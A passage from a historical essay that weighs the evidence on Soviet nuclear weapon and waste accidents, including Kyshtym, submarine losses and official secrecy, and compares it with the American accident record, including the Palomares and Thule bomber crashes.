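Many Russian news outlets took Rogozin's 2018 remark as proof that there had been warheads on board. A headline from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, attributed the same conclusion to Podvig. But in his 2025 paper, Podvig writes only that the submarine may have had 64 warheads on board, and that officials have never confirmed it. Bellona's *Russian official’s offhand remark about nuclear submarine fire ignites fresh speculation* (2018) left the question open. Bellona's Alexander Nikitin, a former submarine officer, said he was not sure,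 but thought the missiles had probably been unarmed, because the Navy fits warheads only in wartime or for patrols, and taking them into a repair yard would be a major violation.

Warheads were probably on board, though the evidence is circumstantial. The submarine was reportedly about to leave on patrol, a time when Nikitin would expect it to be armed, and Rogozin had already admitted that the Navy had broken its rules. If there were no warheads, the first official statement could have been literally true, because a missile without a warhead is not a nuclear weapon. American rules would have required the commander at the scene to confirm the presence of any warheads if the public was in danger. If the *Yekaterinburg*'s missiles had burned, they could have spread radioactive material over a populated area, yet the Navy may not have directly denied that the missiles had warheads until Bellona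 asked six years later.

### From silence to disclosure

Soviet authorities could keep much larger accidents secret for decades. In October 1960 an R-16 missile exploded on its launch pad and killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Strategic Missile Forces, along with nearly 100 others. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, citing the rocket designer Boris Chertok's memoirs, blames the rush to launch before the anniversary of the revolution. Exhausted crews kept working on the missile after it was fully fueled. The government announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash, and the Soviet press admitted the truth only in 1989. This was a missile test, presumably without a nuclear warhead, so it is evidence of Soviet secrecy but does not belong on a list of weapon accidents.

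Official practice began to change with the loss of the submarine K-219. On October 3, 1986, an explosion in one of its missile tubes crippled it off the American coast, and it sank three days later. *Uncovering Soviet Disasters* (Oberg, 1986) describes the announcement that followed as the first time the Soviet Union had admitted losing a submarine at sea. The announcement attributed the sinking to rapid flooding. A transcript that the National Security Archive published thirty years later shows the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, discussing the accident. The government had informed both the Americans and the public, in contrast to its denials after the Chernobyl reactor disaster in April. Mikhail Gorbachev was about to meet Ronald Reagan in Reykjavik, so goodwill may have played a part, but the accident had also happened where the Americans were likely to notice it. The admission is therefore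 weak evidence of how the same leaders would have handled an accident in a closed Soviet port.

After the *Komsomolets* sank in 1989, Soviet authorities sought more scientific help from other countries than ever before because the wreck contained at least two torpedoes with plutonium warheads, according to Montgomery's *The Komsomolets Disaster*. Officers also began to criticize the Navy openly. The National Interest's *‘Sir, We Just Dumped Our Nuclear Weapons’* quotes a 1989 letter to *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, a national newspaper, in which a captain with 30 years in submarines blamed the recent disasters on faulty construction, poor rescue equipment and the slowness of naval agencies.

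Peter Huchthausen, the American naval attaché in Moscow in this period, recalled Russians seeking him out to tell him about accidents. "The veil of fear disappeared," he told the Bangor Daily News. He heard about a 1955 battleship explosion that killed more than 600 men, the loss of a destroyer in 1974 and its cover-up, and a blast that destroyed the Northern Fleet's missile storage area. When he later co-wrote *Hostile Waters*, a book about K-219, he relied largely on Soviet sources because American submariners felt bound by their oath of secrecy. The Russians had taken a similar oath, he said, but theirs had "died with the Soviet Union". Former Soviet officers were therefore more forthcoming than their American counterparts about submarine encounters in the 1980s, so the Soviet record is not always the more secretive one.

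Testimony also revealed events that had left no visible trace. In 1993 General Yury Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defense and warning forces, disclosed the false alarm of September 1983 in a memoir, "Unknown Troops of a Vanished Superpower", published in a Russian military history journal. He wrote that the investigating commission had traced the error to software that misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty that night, later gave his own account in interviews. The false alarm had sunk no ship, killed nobody and contaminated nothing, so outsiders might never have learned of it if the people involved had kept quiet.

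But prominent witnesses can also be wrong. In January 1995, Russian radar detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway, and the next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for authorizing a nuclear strike, to talk to his commanders. Podvig thinks he did not. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed Yeltsin's account, and some evidence suggests that someone demonstrated the terminal to him a day after the launch. Historians relying only on his account would probably overstate the danger.

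### What the Russian government released

The most valuable official disclosure was a white book that the Russian president's office published in 1993 on radioactive waste the country had dumped at sea. It is usually called the Yablokov report, after the environmental adviser Alexei Yablokov. According to a summary by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA 1997), the Soviets had dumped six submarine reactors that still contained spent fuel, ten reactors without fuel, and a shielding assembly from an icebreaker's reactor that also contained spent fuel. Most of the dumping took place in the shallow fjords of Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago. The agency then revised its inventory of waste disposal at sea to include what Russia had reported.

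The white book gives quantities and places under a government's name, which most of the Soviet accident record does not. It also appeared in unusual circumstances, since an insider had already described the dumping publicly, at a Greenpeace event in 1991, and the Russian government was mostly reporting the acts of the Soviet Union, which no longer existed. The subject, pollution of the seas around Russia, was also less sensitive than nuclear weapons. Some of the dumped reactors came from submarines that had had accidents, but the report covered the waste disposal rather than the accidents.

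For accidents, the IAEA had to start with the open literature. Its staff began collecting this information in 1989 and wrote to governments several times during the 1990s, according to its *Inventory of accidents and losses at sea involving radioactive material* (2001). A Russian specialist, Y. Sivintsev, was one of two main contributors, and governments could comment on a draft. That gave Russia a chance to correct mistakes, which makes the inventory better than a popular chronology. However, where an entry came from the open literature and a government did not object, the inventory does not independently confirm the event.

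The Soviet government did keep written records of accidents. In October 1978 the minister of shipbuilding reported to the Communist Party's Central Committee that a barge carrying radioactive waste had sunk (Yegorov 1978, *Report from M.V. Yegorov, Minister of Shipbuilding Industry*). The report is public because a copy was among the papers of the Soviet general and historian Dmitri Volkogonov, now in the Library of Congress. If a minister reported a sunken barge to the party leadership, someone surely reported exploding missiles too. Podvig's "virtually nonexistent" therefore describes what historians can get, not necessarily what Russian archives contain.

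### Nikitin, Pasko and the submarine files

Even in this more open period, people who wrote about accidents could be prosecuted. Alexander Nikitin, a former submarine officer, worked with Bellona on *The Northern Fleet*, a report about radioactive contamination from the fleet's ships and bases. In 1995 the Russian authorities accused him of treason for disclosing state secrets. The security service held him for 11 months, and his case lasted five years. He showed in court that everything he had compiled came from open sources, and the Supreme Court acquitted him in 2000. One of his co-authors was the retired rear admiral Nikolai Mormul, who had published the names of the eight men who died after the reactor accident on the submarine K-19 in 1961.

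Grigory Pasko, a reporter for the Pacific Fleet's newspaper, gave Japanese television a 1993 video of the fleet illegally dumping nuclear waste in the Sea of Japan. The security service arrested him for treason in 1997. In 1999 a court acquitted him of treason but convicted him of abusing his position, and he received an amnesty. He appealed to clear his name and was tried again. In December 2001 a court sentenced him to four years for notes he had taken at a meeting of naval officers. It found that he had intended to pass them to the Japanese but had not done so. He served two-thirds of the sentence.

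Nikitin's acquittal established that a researcher could lawfully assemble published facts, although proving it took him years. Pasko's conviction meant that an insider could go to prison for notes he had never handed over. Anyone with unpublished knowledge of an accident therefore had good reason to keep it private, or to limit a memoir to what others had already disclosed.

Bellona also made an official request, which Alimov (2003) recounts in *Bellona Demands Declassification of Accidents Aboard Soviet Submarines*. Its letter of July 2002 to the defense minister named 15 submarines and asked him to release information about their reactor accidents. The Navy's commander, Vladimir Kuroyedov, replied that the Navy knew of no open sources for such accidents. He acknowledged only the one on K-19, which a Hollywood film had just made famous. A Moscow district court then refused to hear Bellona's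 complaint because it concerned state secrets. In August 2003 the city court agreed that the district court had no jurisdiction, and Pasko prepared to file the complaint with the city court.

Bellona had a good legal argument because Russia's law on state secrets forbids officials to classify information about the state of the environment or about accidents that endanger public health. But before the ministry had released anything, Bellona had to persuade a court that the law applied, and the ministry could call the whole subject a military secret.

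Bellona's list dates a fatal accident on the submarine K-387 to 1967, four years before the shipyard started building the vessel. The correct year may be 1976, with two digits swapped. An official record would settle the date, but without one, later chronologies can repeat the error.

Access has not improved since. The secrecy law normally limits classification to 30 years, so papers on the 1967 silo explosions would have become public in 1997, but a government commission can extend the period. Russia broadened its definition of treason in 2012 to include many kinds of help to foreign organizations, and in 2023 it raised the maximum sentence to life in prison. That year prosecutors also declared Bellona an "undesirable organization", which exposes Russians who work with it to prosecution. Podvig found almost no documents in 2025, and in early 2026 there was still no detailed official account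 of Soviet weapon accidents. Even fuller access might not answer every question, because only incomplete data survive on some accidents, such as the aftermath of a submarine reactor explosion at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, in 1985.

### Are the most serious accidents known?

Podvig says he is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet accidents are known. He has a good argument for this, since so many people became free to talk around 1990. A lost submarine has a crew, families, rescuers and investigators, and a silo explosion that kills 13 soldiers also has many witnesses. Such an event could have stayed secret after the Soviet collapse only if all of these people had kept silent while their colleagues published memoirs and gave interviews.

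Veterans also revealed things that embarrassed their own services. In January 1978 the commander of a warning radar in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the system worked. He hadn't told his superiors, and an alarm about a Chinese missile attack reached the General Staff. An army command center called it off about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. A Russian history of missile defense told this story in 2003. If veterans were willing to publish that, they were probably not hiding every serious weapon accident.

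The dates of some disclosures are harder to reconcile with Podvig's confidence. He learned of the two silo explosions, among the worst accidents in his inventory, from a 2008 article, 41 years after they happened and well after the most open period. He had edited a standard book on Russian nuclear forces in 2001, so he would have been among the first to notice an earlier account. The article he cites for the explosion at Vilyuchinsk also dates from 2008. An accident that only one author has described could easily have stayed unknown. If specialists were still learning of serious accidents that late, in one case from an article about monitoring equipment, there may be others they have not yet learned of.

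Memoirists also choose their subjects. In the preface to his memoir, *Дифферент на корму, или Как это было* ("Down by the Stern, or How It Was"), the retired rear admiral Evdokimenko (2016) recalls that he began writing after the editor of a submariners' almanac told him young Russians were asking how the Soviet Navy had really developed and operated. An author with that purpose has more reason to describe a crew that saved its ship than carelessness at a weapons depot. Votintsev wrote about the forces he had commanded. Memoirs are therefore likely to cover dramatic events at sea much better than routine work in storage and transport, where fewer people were present and secrecy was strictest.

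The 12th Main Directorate of the Defense Ministry has guarded, stored and transported the warheads since 1958. Its semi-official history, *Born of the Atomic Era* (2007), mentions no accidents with non-strategic weapons, the shorter-range arms that made up much of the arsenal. Podvig has found no account of any elsewhere and considers it possible that there were no major ones. The directorate kept these weapons apart from ordinary military units and moved most of them by rail, under a branch that put safety first. Around 1990, during the political and economic collapse, the directorate brought thousands of them home from abroad and from other Soviet republics, apparently without incident. Podvig finds this remarkable, but he says some incidents may have gone unreported.

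The directorate's history is very weak evidence for a clean record. It mentions no accidents, but a book celebrating the work of a secret service would probably leave them out even if they had happened. The American incident file, which includes an overturned van and dropped warheads, makes it hard to believe that so many Soviet movements produced no minor mishaps, but it does not show that the Soviet Union had a major accident.

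Podvig's confidence is therefore reasonable for accidents that sank a ship, destroyed a silo or killed many people. For accidents inside the closed system of depots and trains, the absence of reports is much weaker evidence that none happened. His claim also concerns which events happened, and historians know far less about how dangerous they were. At Goldsboro, it took Sandia's engineers to establish which switches had worked and how far the bomb had gone toward a detonation. At Vilyuchinsk, an exploding missile threw a warhead into the water, and the public account gives no detail about the warhead's condition except that it was undamaged.

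## Foreign intelligence and physical traces of Soviet accidents

Foreigners could notice some Soviet accidents even when no Soviet official or veteran talked, because the accidents spread radioactivity, emptied villages or sank ships. The most informative case is the 1957 explosion of a waste tank in the Urals, which the Soviet government did not admit for almost 32 years. It happened in weapons production, so it does not belong in a comparison with the American list of 32 weapon accidents. But researchers can now check what foreigners believed about it against Soviet records, which they cannot do for most Soviet weapon accidents.

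### The explosion near Kyshtym

Mayak, a secret plant near the town of Kyshtym, made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. It kept its most radioactive waste in water-cooled metal tanks inside concrete vaults. In September 1957 one tank's cooling failed. Radioactive decay heated the waste until the water boiled away, and the remaining dry nitrate salts reached about 350°C. On September 29 they exploded and threw off the tank's 160-ton concrete cover.

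The best technical account is a 2017 paper by A. V. Akleyev and colleagues, who used Soviet-era documents. *Soviet nuclear disasters*, a blog essay, quotes it at length. The tank held about 20 million curies (an older unit of radioactivity). About nine-tenths of this fell within five kilometers of the tank, and the wind carried the other 2 million curies to the north-northeast. Published figures for the release differ by a factor of ten because some writers give 20 million curies and others give 2 million.

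The authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people and demolished their villages without explaining why. Thomas Rabl writes in a 2012 article for the Environment & Society Portal that local newspapers mistook the strange colors in the sky for polar lights. The plant's workers lived in a closed city and had signed oaths of secrecy, according to Kate Brown's *The Kyshtym Explosion*.

### What the CIA had learned by 1960

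Rabl writes that by 1960 informants and aerial photographs had given the CIA a clear picture of the accident. The CIA's files do not bear this out. In 1977 the agency listed 29 items on the subject in a letter, which is among the papers in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*. Only six of the dated items are from before 1961. The CIA released three of those six, and all three are secondhand:

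- In May 1958 the CIA reported that Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels World's Fair were talking about an accidental atomic explosion in the Chelyabinsk region that spring. Many people believed that several score had died.
- In March 1959 a source described an accident at a plant in Kasli, near Kyshtym, in the winter of 1957. Food shops in another town had closed, and trucks had brought in new supplies. A few leading citizens had angered everyone else by wearing small radiation counters.
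- In August 1959 the CIA reported that an accident at an unknown date had contaminated soil in the region, and that the authorities had resettled the inhabitants of several places.

A more detailed report followed in February 1961. Its source had seen signs on the Techa River forbidding people to drink the water, and he knew that health officials checked the peasants' food at the entrance to the Chelyabinsk market. He thought an explosion had wrecked part of the plant in March 1958, but he could not say whether it was nuclear or chemical.

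By 1960, the CIA had good reason to believe that an accident had contaminated land near Kyshtym and driven people from their homes, but it did not have a reliable date, a cause or a death toll. A U-2 spy plane flew over the area in July 1959, but clouds hid nearly everything of interest, and the first clear pictures came from a satellite in September 1961. In an October 1981 assessment, reprinted in BACM Research's *Chernobyl Nuclear Accident Documents*, CIA analysts called the lack of early photographs their most serious problem.

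### Medvedev's account and the documents of 1977

In November 1976 Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet geneticist living in England, wrote in the magazine *New Scientist* that buried nuclear waste had overheated and erupted "like a violent volcano", killing hundreds of people. He wrongly placed the site near the town of Blagoveshchensk. American energy officials knew of no nuclear installation there, and CIA photo analysts searched the area and found no waste burial site.

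Medvedev then built a stronger case from Soviet scientific journals. *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982) describes his method. He assumed that Soviet ecologists would have used such a large contaminated area for research, so he collected their articles on radioactivity in nature. He used the plants and animals they mentioned to trace their fieldwork to a large area east of Kyshtym. Researchers at Oak Ridge, an American government laboratory, reviewed more than 150 such articles in 1979 and agreed with him about the area. Because they followed his method, their study was not a fully independent check.

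Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had emigrated to Israel, gave independent testimony. In 1960 he had driven along the highway between Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk and passed a sign that told drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometers. He saw no villages or herds, only the chimneys of destroyed houses. Tumerman distinguished what he had seen from what people in the region had told him, that a military nuclear plant had exploded and there were perhaps hundreds of victims.

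Critical Mass, an American citizens' group that campaigned on nuclear energy, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the CIA what it knew about the disaster. In November 1977 the agency sent 14 items and withheld 15. Three of the 14 were press items, and the other 11 had deletions. The CIA's reasons included classification, the protection of intelligence sources and the privacy of individuals. The group's director, Richard Pollock, accused the agency of hiding the disaster for nearly 20 years and planned to sue for the rest, according to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*.

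American law had thus made a small part of the Soviet record public when nobody could get anything from Moscow. When American nuclear regulators visited the Soviet Union around that time, they showed their hosts a *New York Times* article about the accident. The Soviet officials replied that they knew nothing of such incidents and dealt only with peaceful power plants.

### Why American experts doubted him

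Several American experts accepted that there was contamination but rejected Medvedev's explanation. In January 1978 Dale Myers, a senior official at the Department of Energy, wrote to a congressman that the department could not conceive of a credible accident in which radioactive waste exploded. He assumed that the Soviets had stored their waste much as the Americans did. In the journal *Science* in 1979, W. Stratton and colleagues called a tank explosion "most improbable", because engineers could calculate the heat in advance and design reliable cooling. They instead suggested fallout from bomb tests in the Arctic, more than 1,000 miles from Kyshtym.

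Soran and Stillman worked at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, and wrote their analysis at the Department of Energy's request. They attributed the contamination mainly to years of carelessness. In their view, leaking reactor fuel had polluted the Techa River, acid fumes from the plant's smokestack had killed the vegetation, and the Soviets had probably poured liquid waste into an open lake bed. They allowed that chemicals in a dried-out waste pond might have exploded, but concluded that rumor had probably embellished a series of fairly minor incidents.

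The CIA's 1981 assessment came closer. Its analysts could see an evacuated corridor 5 to 10 kilometers wide and 70 to 80 kilometers long, a shape that usually results from a release into the air. They knew from Soviet ecology papers that the contamination contained long-lived fission products but little cesium-137. They noted that a single large waste tank would match this if the Soviets had removed the cesium from it, but they set the idea aside because the photographs showed no sign of an exploded tank. The earliest clear photographs were taken four years after the explosion, so the absence of visible damage was weak evidence.

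In June 1989 a Soviet deputy minister, Boris Nikipelov, confirmed that a tank of radioactive waste had exploded. He said the explosion released 2 million curies and left a radioactive trail 105 kilometers long and 8 to 9 kilometers wide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. The news agency Tass attributed the long secrecy to the plant's military nature and claimed that there had been no casualties. Deseret News' *USSR admits '57 N-blast at weapons plant* notes that the admission came during a local dispute over a new nuclear power plant. Domestic pressure may therefore have mattered more by then than anything foreigners had published.

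Medvedev was right about the waste explosion and the large contaminated area, and the tank's contents were indeed low in cesium because the plant had extracted it. His claim that hundreds of people died has less support. Akleyev and colleagues found that, over 30 years, leukemia deaths were no more common among exposed people than among unexposed people, and they attributed only 27 of 1,426 cancers to the accident. Their health data do not establish what happened to plant workers and cleanup crews.

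Mistakes in foreign intelligence on a closed country can make a count of its accidents too high as well as too low. The CIA's informants dated an explosion to the winter of 1957, the spring of 1958 or the spring of 1961. One of Soran and Stillman's sources told what seems to be the 1961 story but dated it to April 1960. Critical Mass took that story for a second nuclear accident. The CIA's analysts listed five accidents or events at Kyshtym in the 1950s, including a reactor failure and an explosion of stored chemicals, partly to account for reports that the tank explosion may explain.

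### Was the CIA protecting the nuclear industry?

For the first two decades, little supports Rabl's argument that the CIA kept its documents from the public to protect the image of the young nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford, the American plutonium site in Washington State. None of the released reports from 1958 to 1961 mentions American industry. The CIA also had no clear account to suppress, and an intelligence agency would not normally publish its informants' reports.

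The best evidence for Rabl's view dates from October 1978. The CIA's panel of nuclear experts had suggested publishing an unclassified account to correct exaggerated press stories. An official advised the director against it in a memo, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978). He pointed out that Americans were arguing fiercely about nuclear power and waste storage, and warned that the agency could "get caught in the middle of this one". So American nuclear politics did give the CIA a reason to keep quiet.

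But protecting the industry would have been a reason to publish. The same official called an explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event" and thought that Medvedev had greatly exaggerated. If the agency had published that view, Americans would have heard what the industry wanted them to hear, that stored waste had not exploded. He seems to have wanted to keep his agency out of a quarrel.

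The Department of Energy had a stronger motive, because it was responsible for Hanford's waste tanks. Soran and Stillman wrote in their introduction that Medvedev's claims bore heavily on nuclear waste disposal in the United States. Yet nothing in the released papers suggests that the department's experts knew the truth and hid it. They probably believed what they wrote, having inferred that Soviet tanks were safe because their own were. The 15 items that the CIA withheld in 1977 could change this judgment. One of them, a 1961 paper from its scientific intelligence office, may have gone further than the informants' reports.

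### Naval accidents in American files

American files also became a source on the Soviet Navy. *Meltdown at Sea* (Kaplan, 1986), published on May 2, six days after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, described U.S. Navy and CIA documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents indicated that the Soviet Navy had had at least 12 major nuclear accidents at sea, in which three submarines sank and several hundred men died.

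In many of these cases the Americans or their allies had simply seen a ship in trouble. In August 1978 a Soviet missile submarine lay without power northwest of Scotland. In August 1980 British personnel saw bodies on the deck of a burning submarine off Okinawa. In February 1982 another submarine surfaced off Newfoundland, and the Soviets towed it home. Observers could tell that a vessel had lost power, but they often couldn't tell why or how many men had died.

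Other cases came from informants. According to a CIA report, a nuclear torpedo leaked radiation aboard a submarine off North America in December 1972, and the crew sealed the torpedo room with men inside. This would count as a weapon accident under the Pentagon's definition, but Podvig's inventory of Soviet accidents doesn't include it. If the report is correct, the inventory is missing a fatal or near-fatal accident that left nothing for outsiders to see. The evidence is weak, though, because Kaplan's article cites no source besides the CIA report.

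Some of the reports contain errors. Kaplan describes two Soviet submarines lost in 1970, one near Spain in April and one off the Faroe Islands. Ølgaard (1996), in *Accidents in Nuclear Ships*, lists only one Soviet nuclear submarine that sank that year, the K-8 in April, so Kaplan's two reports probably concern the same loss. Ølgaard, a Danish nuclear engineer, reviewed 54 reported Soviet events and discarded 19, mostly for lack of credible information. He warned that navies play accidents down, that anti-nuclear groups may exaggerate them, and that many people who pass on the stories do not understand reactors.

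American intelligence also missed a great deal. In August 1985 a reactor exploded during refueling at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, and killed ten men. Kaplan's article, published nine months later, does not describe any such accident. The explosion stayed secret until after the Soviet Union dissolved, according to The National Interest's *Chernobyl At Sea* (2019). It was among the worst accidents in the history of nuclear ships, yet the fallout trace on land was only about 3.5 kilometers long, according to *Chazhma Bay, Russia*. A severe accident can therefore go unnoticed abroad if its effects stay within a closed area.

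Even an accident in open water may leave little radioactivity to measure. In June 1989 the reactor of the submarine K-192 lost coolant near Bear Island, between Norway and Svalbard. Norwegian authorities sampled the water soon afterwards and found little radioactivity. The results were similar for what appears to have been the wreck of the *Komsomolets*, which had sunk two months earlier. The Washington Post reported that the water contained less than 0.1 becquerel per kilogram, a level the Norwegian scientists considered insignificant. Such measurements put an upper limit on the pollution without relying on the Soviet Navy's word, but they would not have revealed either accident if nobody had known where to sample.

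### Detections since Chernobyl

Radioactive gas and dust are harder to contain than a leak into the sea. In April 1986, alarms at radiation detectors in countries hundreds of miles away forced the Soviet government to admit the Chernobyl accident. The Kyshtym plume of 1957 was much smaller and came down deep inside the country. Tass later put it at 2 million curies, compared with 50 million at Chernobyl.

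Mayak probably released another radioactive cloud in 2017, sixty years after the tank explosion. That October, monitoring stations in Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in reactor fuel. A team of scientists concluded in 2019 that the most likely source was a fire or explosion at Mayak while the plant was reprocessing spent fuel for an Italian laboratory. The New Daily's *Russia's closed cities hold the secrets to global nuclear disasters* reports that Russia's nuclear agency denied any incident at Mayak, although the country's weather service had acknowledged extremely high contamination in the air around the Urals. The measurements showed that there had been a release and roughly where it came from, but the operator still hasn't given an account of the cause that outsiders could check.

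On August 8, 2019, an explosion near Nyonoksa, a missile test site on the White Sea, killed five scientists. Russian officials released few details, but a government can withhold a technical report much more easily than it can conceal deaths from a whole town. The funeral took place in Sarov, the closed city where Russia designs nuclear weapons, which suggested the sort of work the scientists had been doing.

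### Accidents without a trace

Fallout, sinkings and large explosions can reveal an accident to outsiders, who may also be able to inspect a sunken vessel. When the submarine K-219 sank in 1986, Politburo members worried that the Americans would try to salvage parts of it, as a transcript published by the National Security Archive shows. Most weapon accidents leave no such evidence. Satellites and air filters will not detect a crew dropping a warhead in a depot or a wiring fault moving a bomb's arming switch.

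The American record suggests how much foreign observers would miss. Besides the contamination at Palomares and Thule, they might have noticed some of the bomber crashes and the Damascus missile explosion, but not the tritium leak in the Jupiter warhead or the misplaced switches on the B-52's hydrogen bombs. At Goldsboro they would have seen a plane crash, but not learned how close one of the bombs had come to detonating.

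American intelligence on Soviet weapons had the same limits. In a 1971 estimate, also in the BACM Research collection, analysts reported that debris from Soviet underground tests had been drifting across the border more often. But they had almost no information on how many weapons the Soviets had stockpiled, or of which types, so they were unlikely to hear about many of the weapons that workers had dropped.

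This makes the known accidents of a closed state look unusually severe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open and a closed program each have 10 severe accidents and 200 minor ones. Severe accidents become public nine times out of ten in both. Minor ones become public half the time in the open program and one time in twenty in the closed one. The expected records are then:

| Program | Severe accidents on record | Minor accidents on record | Severe share of the record |
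|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Closed | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Although the two programs are equally safe, the closed one appears to have far fewer but much worse accidents. Leitenberg's low ratio of minor to major Soviet accidents is consistent with this pattern.

Comparing only accidents too visible to hide would avoid this bias, and it would work best for the years after 1961, when satellites could photograph Soviet sites clearly. But it would leave out some of the most dangerous events. An accident that nearly sets off a hydrogen bomb may do less visible damage than a burning fuel tank, and in a closed state outsiders learn of it only if a witness reports it.

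## How each country handled its weapons

Most of the recorded American accidents involved aircraft, while Soviet bombers apparently almost never took off with nuclear weapons. In that case, the American list would be much longer than the Soviet one even if both countries had been equally open. Leitenberg argued in his 1995 draft that a country's nuclear weapon accidents should depend on how many weapons it has, how it deploys and moves them, and the standard accident rate per mile, and that the same must apply to every nuclear state. The first two variables measure exposure to accidents.

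### The American accidents by type

The table sorts the 32 entries in the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* by what was carrying or holding the weapons.

| Type of accident | Number |
|---|---|
| Bombers on airborne alert | 4 |
| Other bombers and naval patrol planes in flight, including takeoff | 14 |
| Transport planes | 3 |
| Warplanes on the ground or on a ship | 6 |
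| **All aircraft** | **27** |
| Missiles on land | 3 |
| Storage and dismantling | 1 |
| Ships and submarines | 1 |
| **All accidents** | **32** |

A few entries could be classified differently. In July 1956 a B-47 with no weapons on board slid off a runway into a building where several bombs were stored. The table lists this as an aircraft accident, but it could count as a storage accident. In December 1965 a Navy A-4 rolled off the elevator of an aircraft carrier and sank with its pilot and its bomb. This is also listed as an aircraft accident, but it could count as a ship accident. The one entry under ships and submarines reads only "Details remain classified", but it almost certainly refers to the submarine *Scorpion*, which sank in the Atlantic in May 1968.

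Airborne alert accounts for surprisingly few of the American accidents, given how often people blame the practice for the length of the list. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011) counts five, including a B-52 that broke up in a storm over Maryland in January 1964. The table puts that accident among the other flights because the Pentagon's entry says the bomber was flying to its home base, with no connections between the bombs and the aircraft. With or without it, airborne alert accounts for only about one accident in seven.

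Leitenberg attributed the early American peak to airborne alert by B-47s and B-52s and to weapons kept ready for quick use. But fifteen of the 32 accidents had happened by the end of 1958, when airborne alert was still being tested, and none of the fifteen involved a B-52. The B-47s on the list were mostly flying to overseas bases, taking part in exercises or standing on the ground. To explain most of the list, the exposure argument has to rest on the broader fact that American crews routinely put nuclear weapons on aircraft, whether to transport them, to practice or to wait for war.

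The official descriptions of these flights are not always reliable. The Pentagon states in its introduction that training flights never carry nuclear weapons, yet one of its entries describes a B-50 that crashed in Ohio in 1950 on a "training mission" with a bomb on board.

### How airborne alert worked

Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force that operated the long-range bombers, feared that a surprise attack would destroy them on the ground. From 1958 it tested keeping some B-52s in the air at all times, and from 1961 it did so under the name Chrome Dome. A typical flight went like this:

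1. Ground crews loaded the bomber with live hydrogen bombs. According to Kristensen (2004), in *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*, it usually carried four B28s, the type of bomb in the Lakenheath fire, or two larger ones.
2. The bomber flew a set route. One led across the Atlantic to the Mediterranean, one around Canada, and another from Alaska toward Japan. A separate bomber circled above Thule in Greenland to keep watch on the radar station there, which was vital for warning of a missile attack.
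3. Tanker planes refueled the bomber in the air. It flew close behind the tanker while a rigid pipe, the boom, delivered the fuel. This happened more than once on a flight.
4. After about 24 hours the bomber landed, still carrying its bombs, and another crew took over the route.

Unlike many bombs of the 1950s, the B28 had its nuclear material built in, so a crash could spread plutonium.

*Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991), an official history of Strategic Air Command (SAC), gives the number of B-52s in the air on the last day of each year. From 1959 to 1967 it ranged from 3 to 12 and averaged almost nine. If those days were typical, SAC launched about 28,000 flights of 24 hours each under the program. The same history reports more than 6,000 flights by 1961, which is consistent with the estimate of about 6,200 from the 1959 and 1960 numbers.

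The year-end figures don't include the peak during the Cuban missile crisis in the autumn of 1962, when SAC flew up to 75 B-52 sorties a day, supported by about 133 tanker flights (Ritter 2012, *SAC during the 13 Days of the Cuban Missile Crisis*). A month at that level would bring the total to about 30,000 flights and more than 700,000 hours in the air with hydrogen bombs. Four crashes in 30,000 flights is one for every 7,500. Even at that rate, keeping nine bombers in the air every day means a crash about every two years.

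### Palomares and Thule

The first two crashes on airborne alert happened in early 1961, at Goldsboro and near Yuba City in California, and did not stop the program. The next two happened abroad.

On January 17, 1966, a B-52 approached its tanker slightly too fast during its third refueling, off the coast of Spain. The tanker's boom struck the bomber's frame, and the left wing broke off. Both aircraft crashed, killing seven of the eleven men aboard. Three hydrogen bombs fell on land near the village of Palomares. The conventional explosives in two of them went off on impact and scattered plutonium, and American crews later shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States. The fourth bomb fell into the sea. The Navy searched with more than 30 ships and the small submersible *Alvin*, and recovered it after 80 days with its switch still at "safe". On Defense Secretary McNamara's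 orders, sailors taped over the bomb's markings before press photographers took pictures of it.

On January 21, 1968, the bomber watching over Thule caught fire because someone had put extra seat cushions too close to a heat source. The crew used up their fire extinguishers and bailed out over the ice in the dark. Six of the seven survived. The aircraft hit the sea ice about seven miles from the runway, and all four bombs burned. Cleanup crews worked in temperatures averaging about minus 25 degrees Fahrenheit, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water. The Americans first wanted to leave the wreckage in place, but Denmark insisted that they remove it, according to *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026).

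SAC's history claims that the recovery team removed the bomber's four weapons and "all possible traces of radioactive material", but the Pentagon's own list mentions an unknown amount of dispersed contamination. Records in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland* (2025) show that American crews also searched underwater for a missing weapon component.

The accidents seem to have reduced the number of flights in two steps. SAC had twelve B-52s in the air on the last day of 1965, about two weeks before Palomares, and three at the end of 1966. SAC's figures make it much more likely that the reduction came after Palomares, although Air & Space Forces Magazine puts it before. On the day after the Thule crash, SAC ordered the nuclear weapons off the remaining flights, surely in response to the crash. Its historians insist that the two accidents alone would not have ended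 the program, and cost and the new missiles did matter too. SAC kept bombers on the ground, armed and ready to take off, until September 1991.

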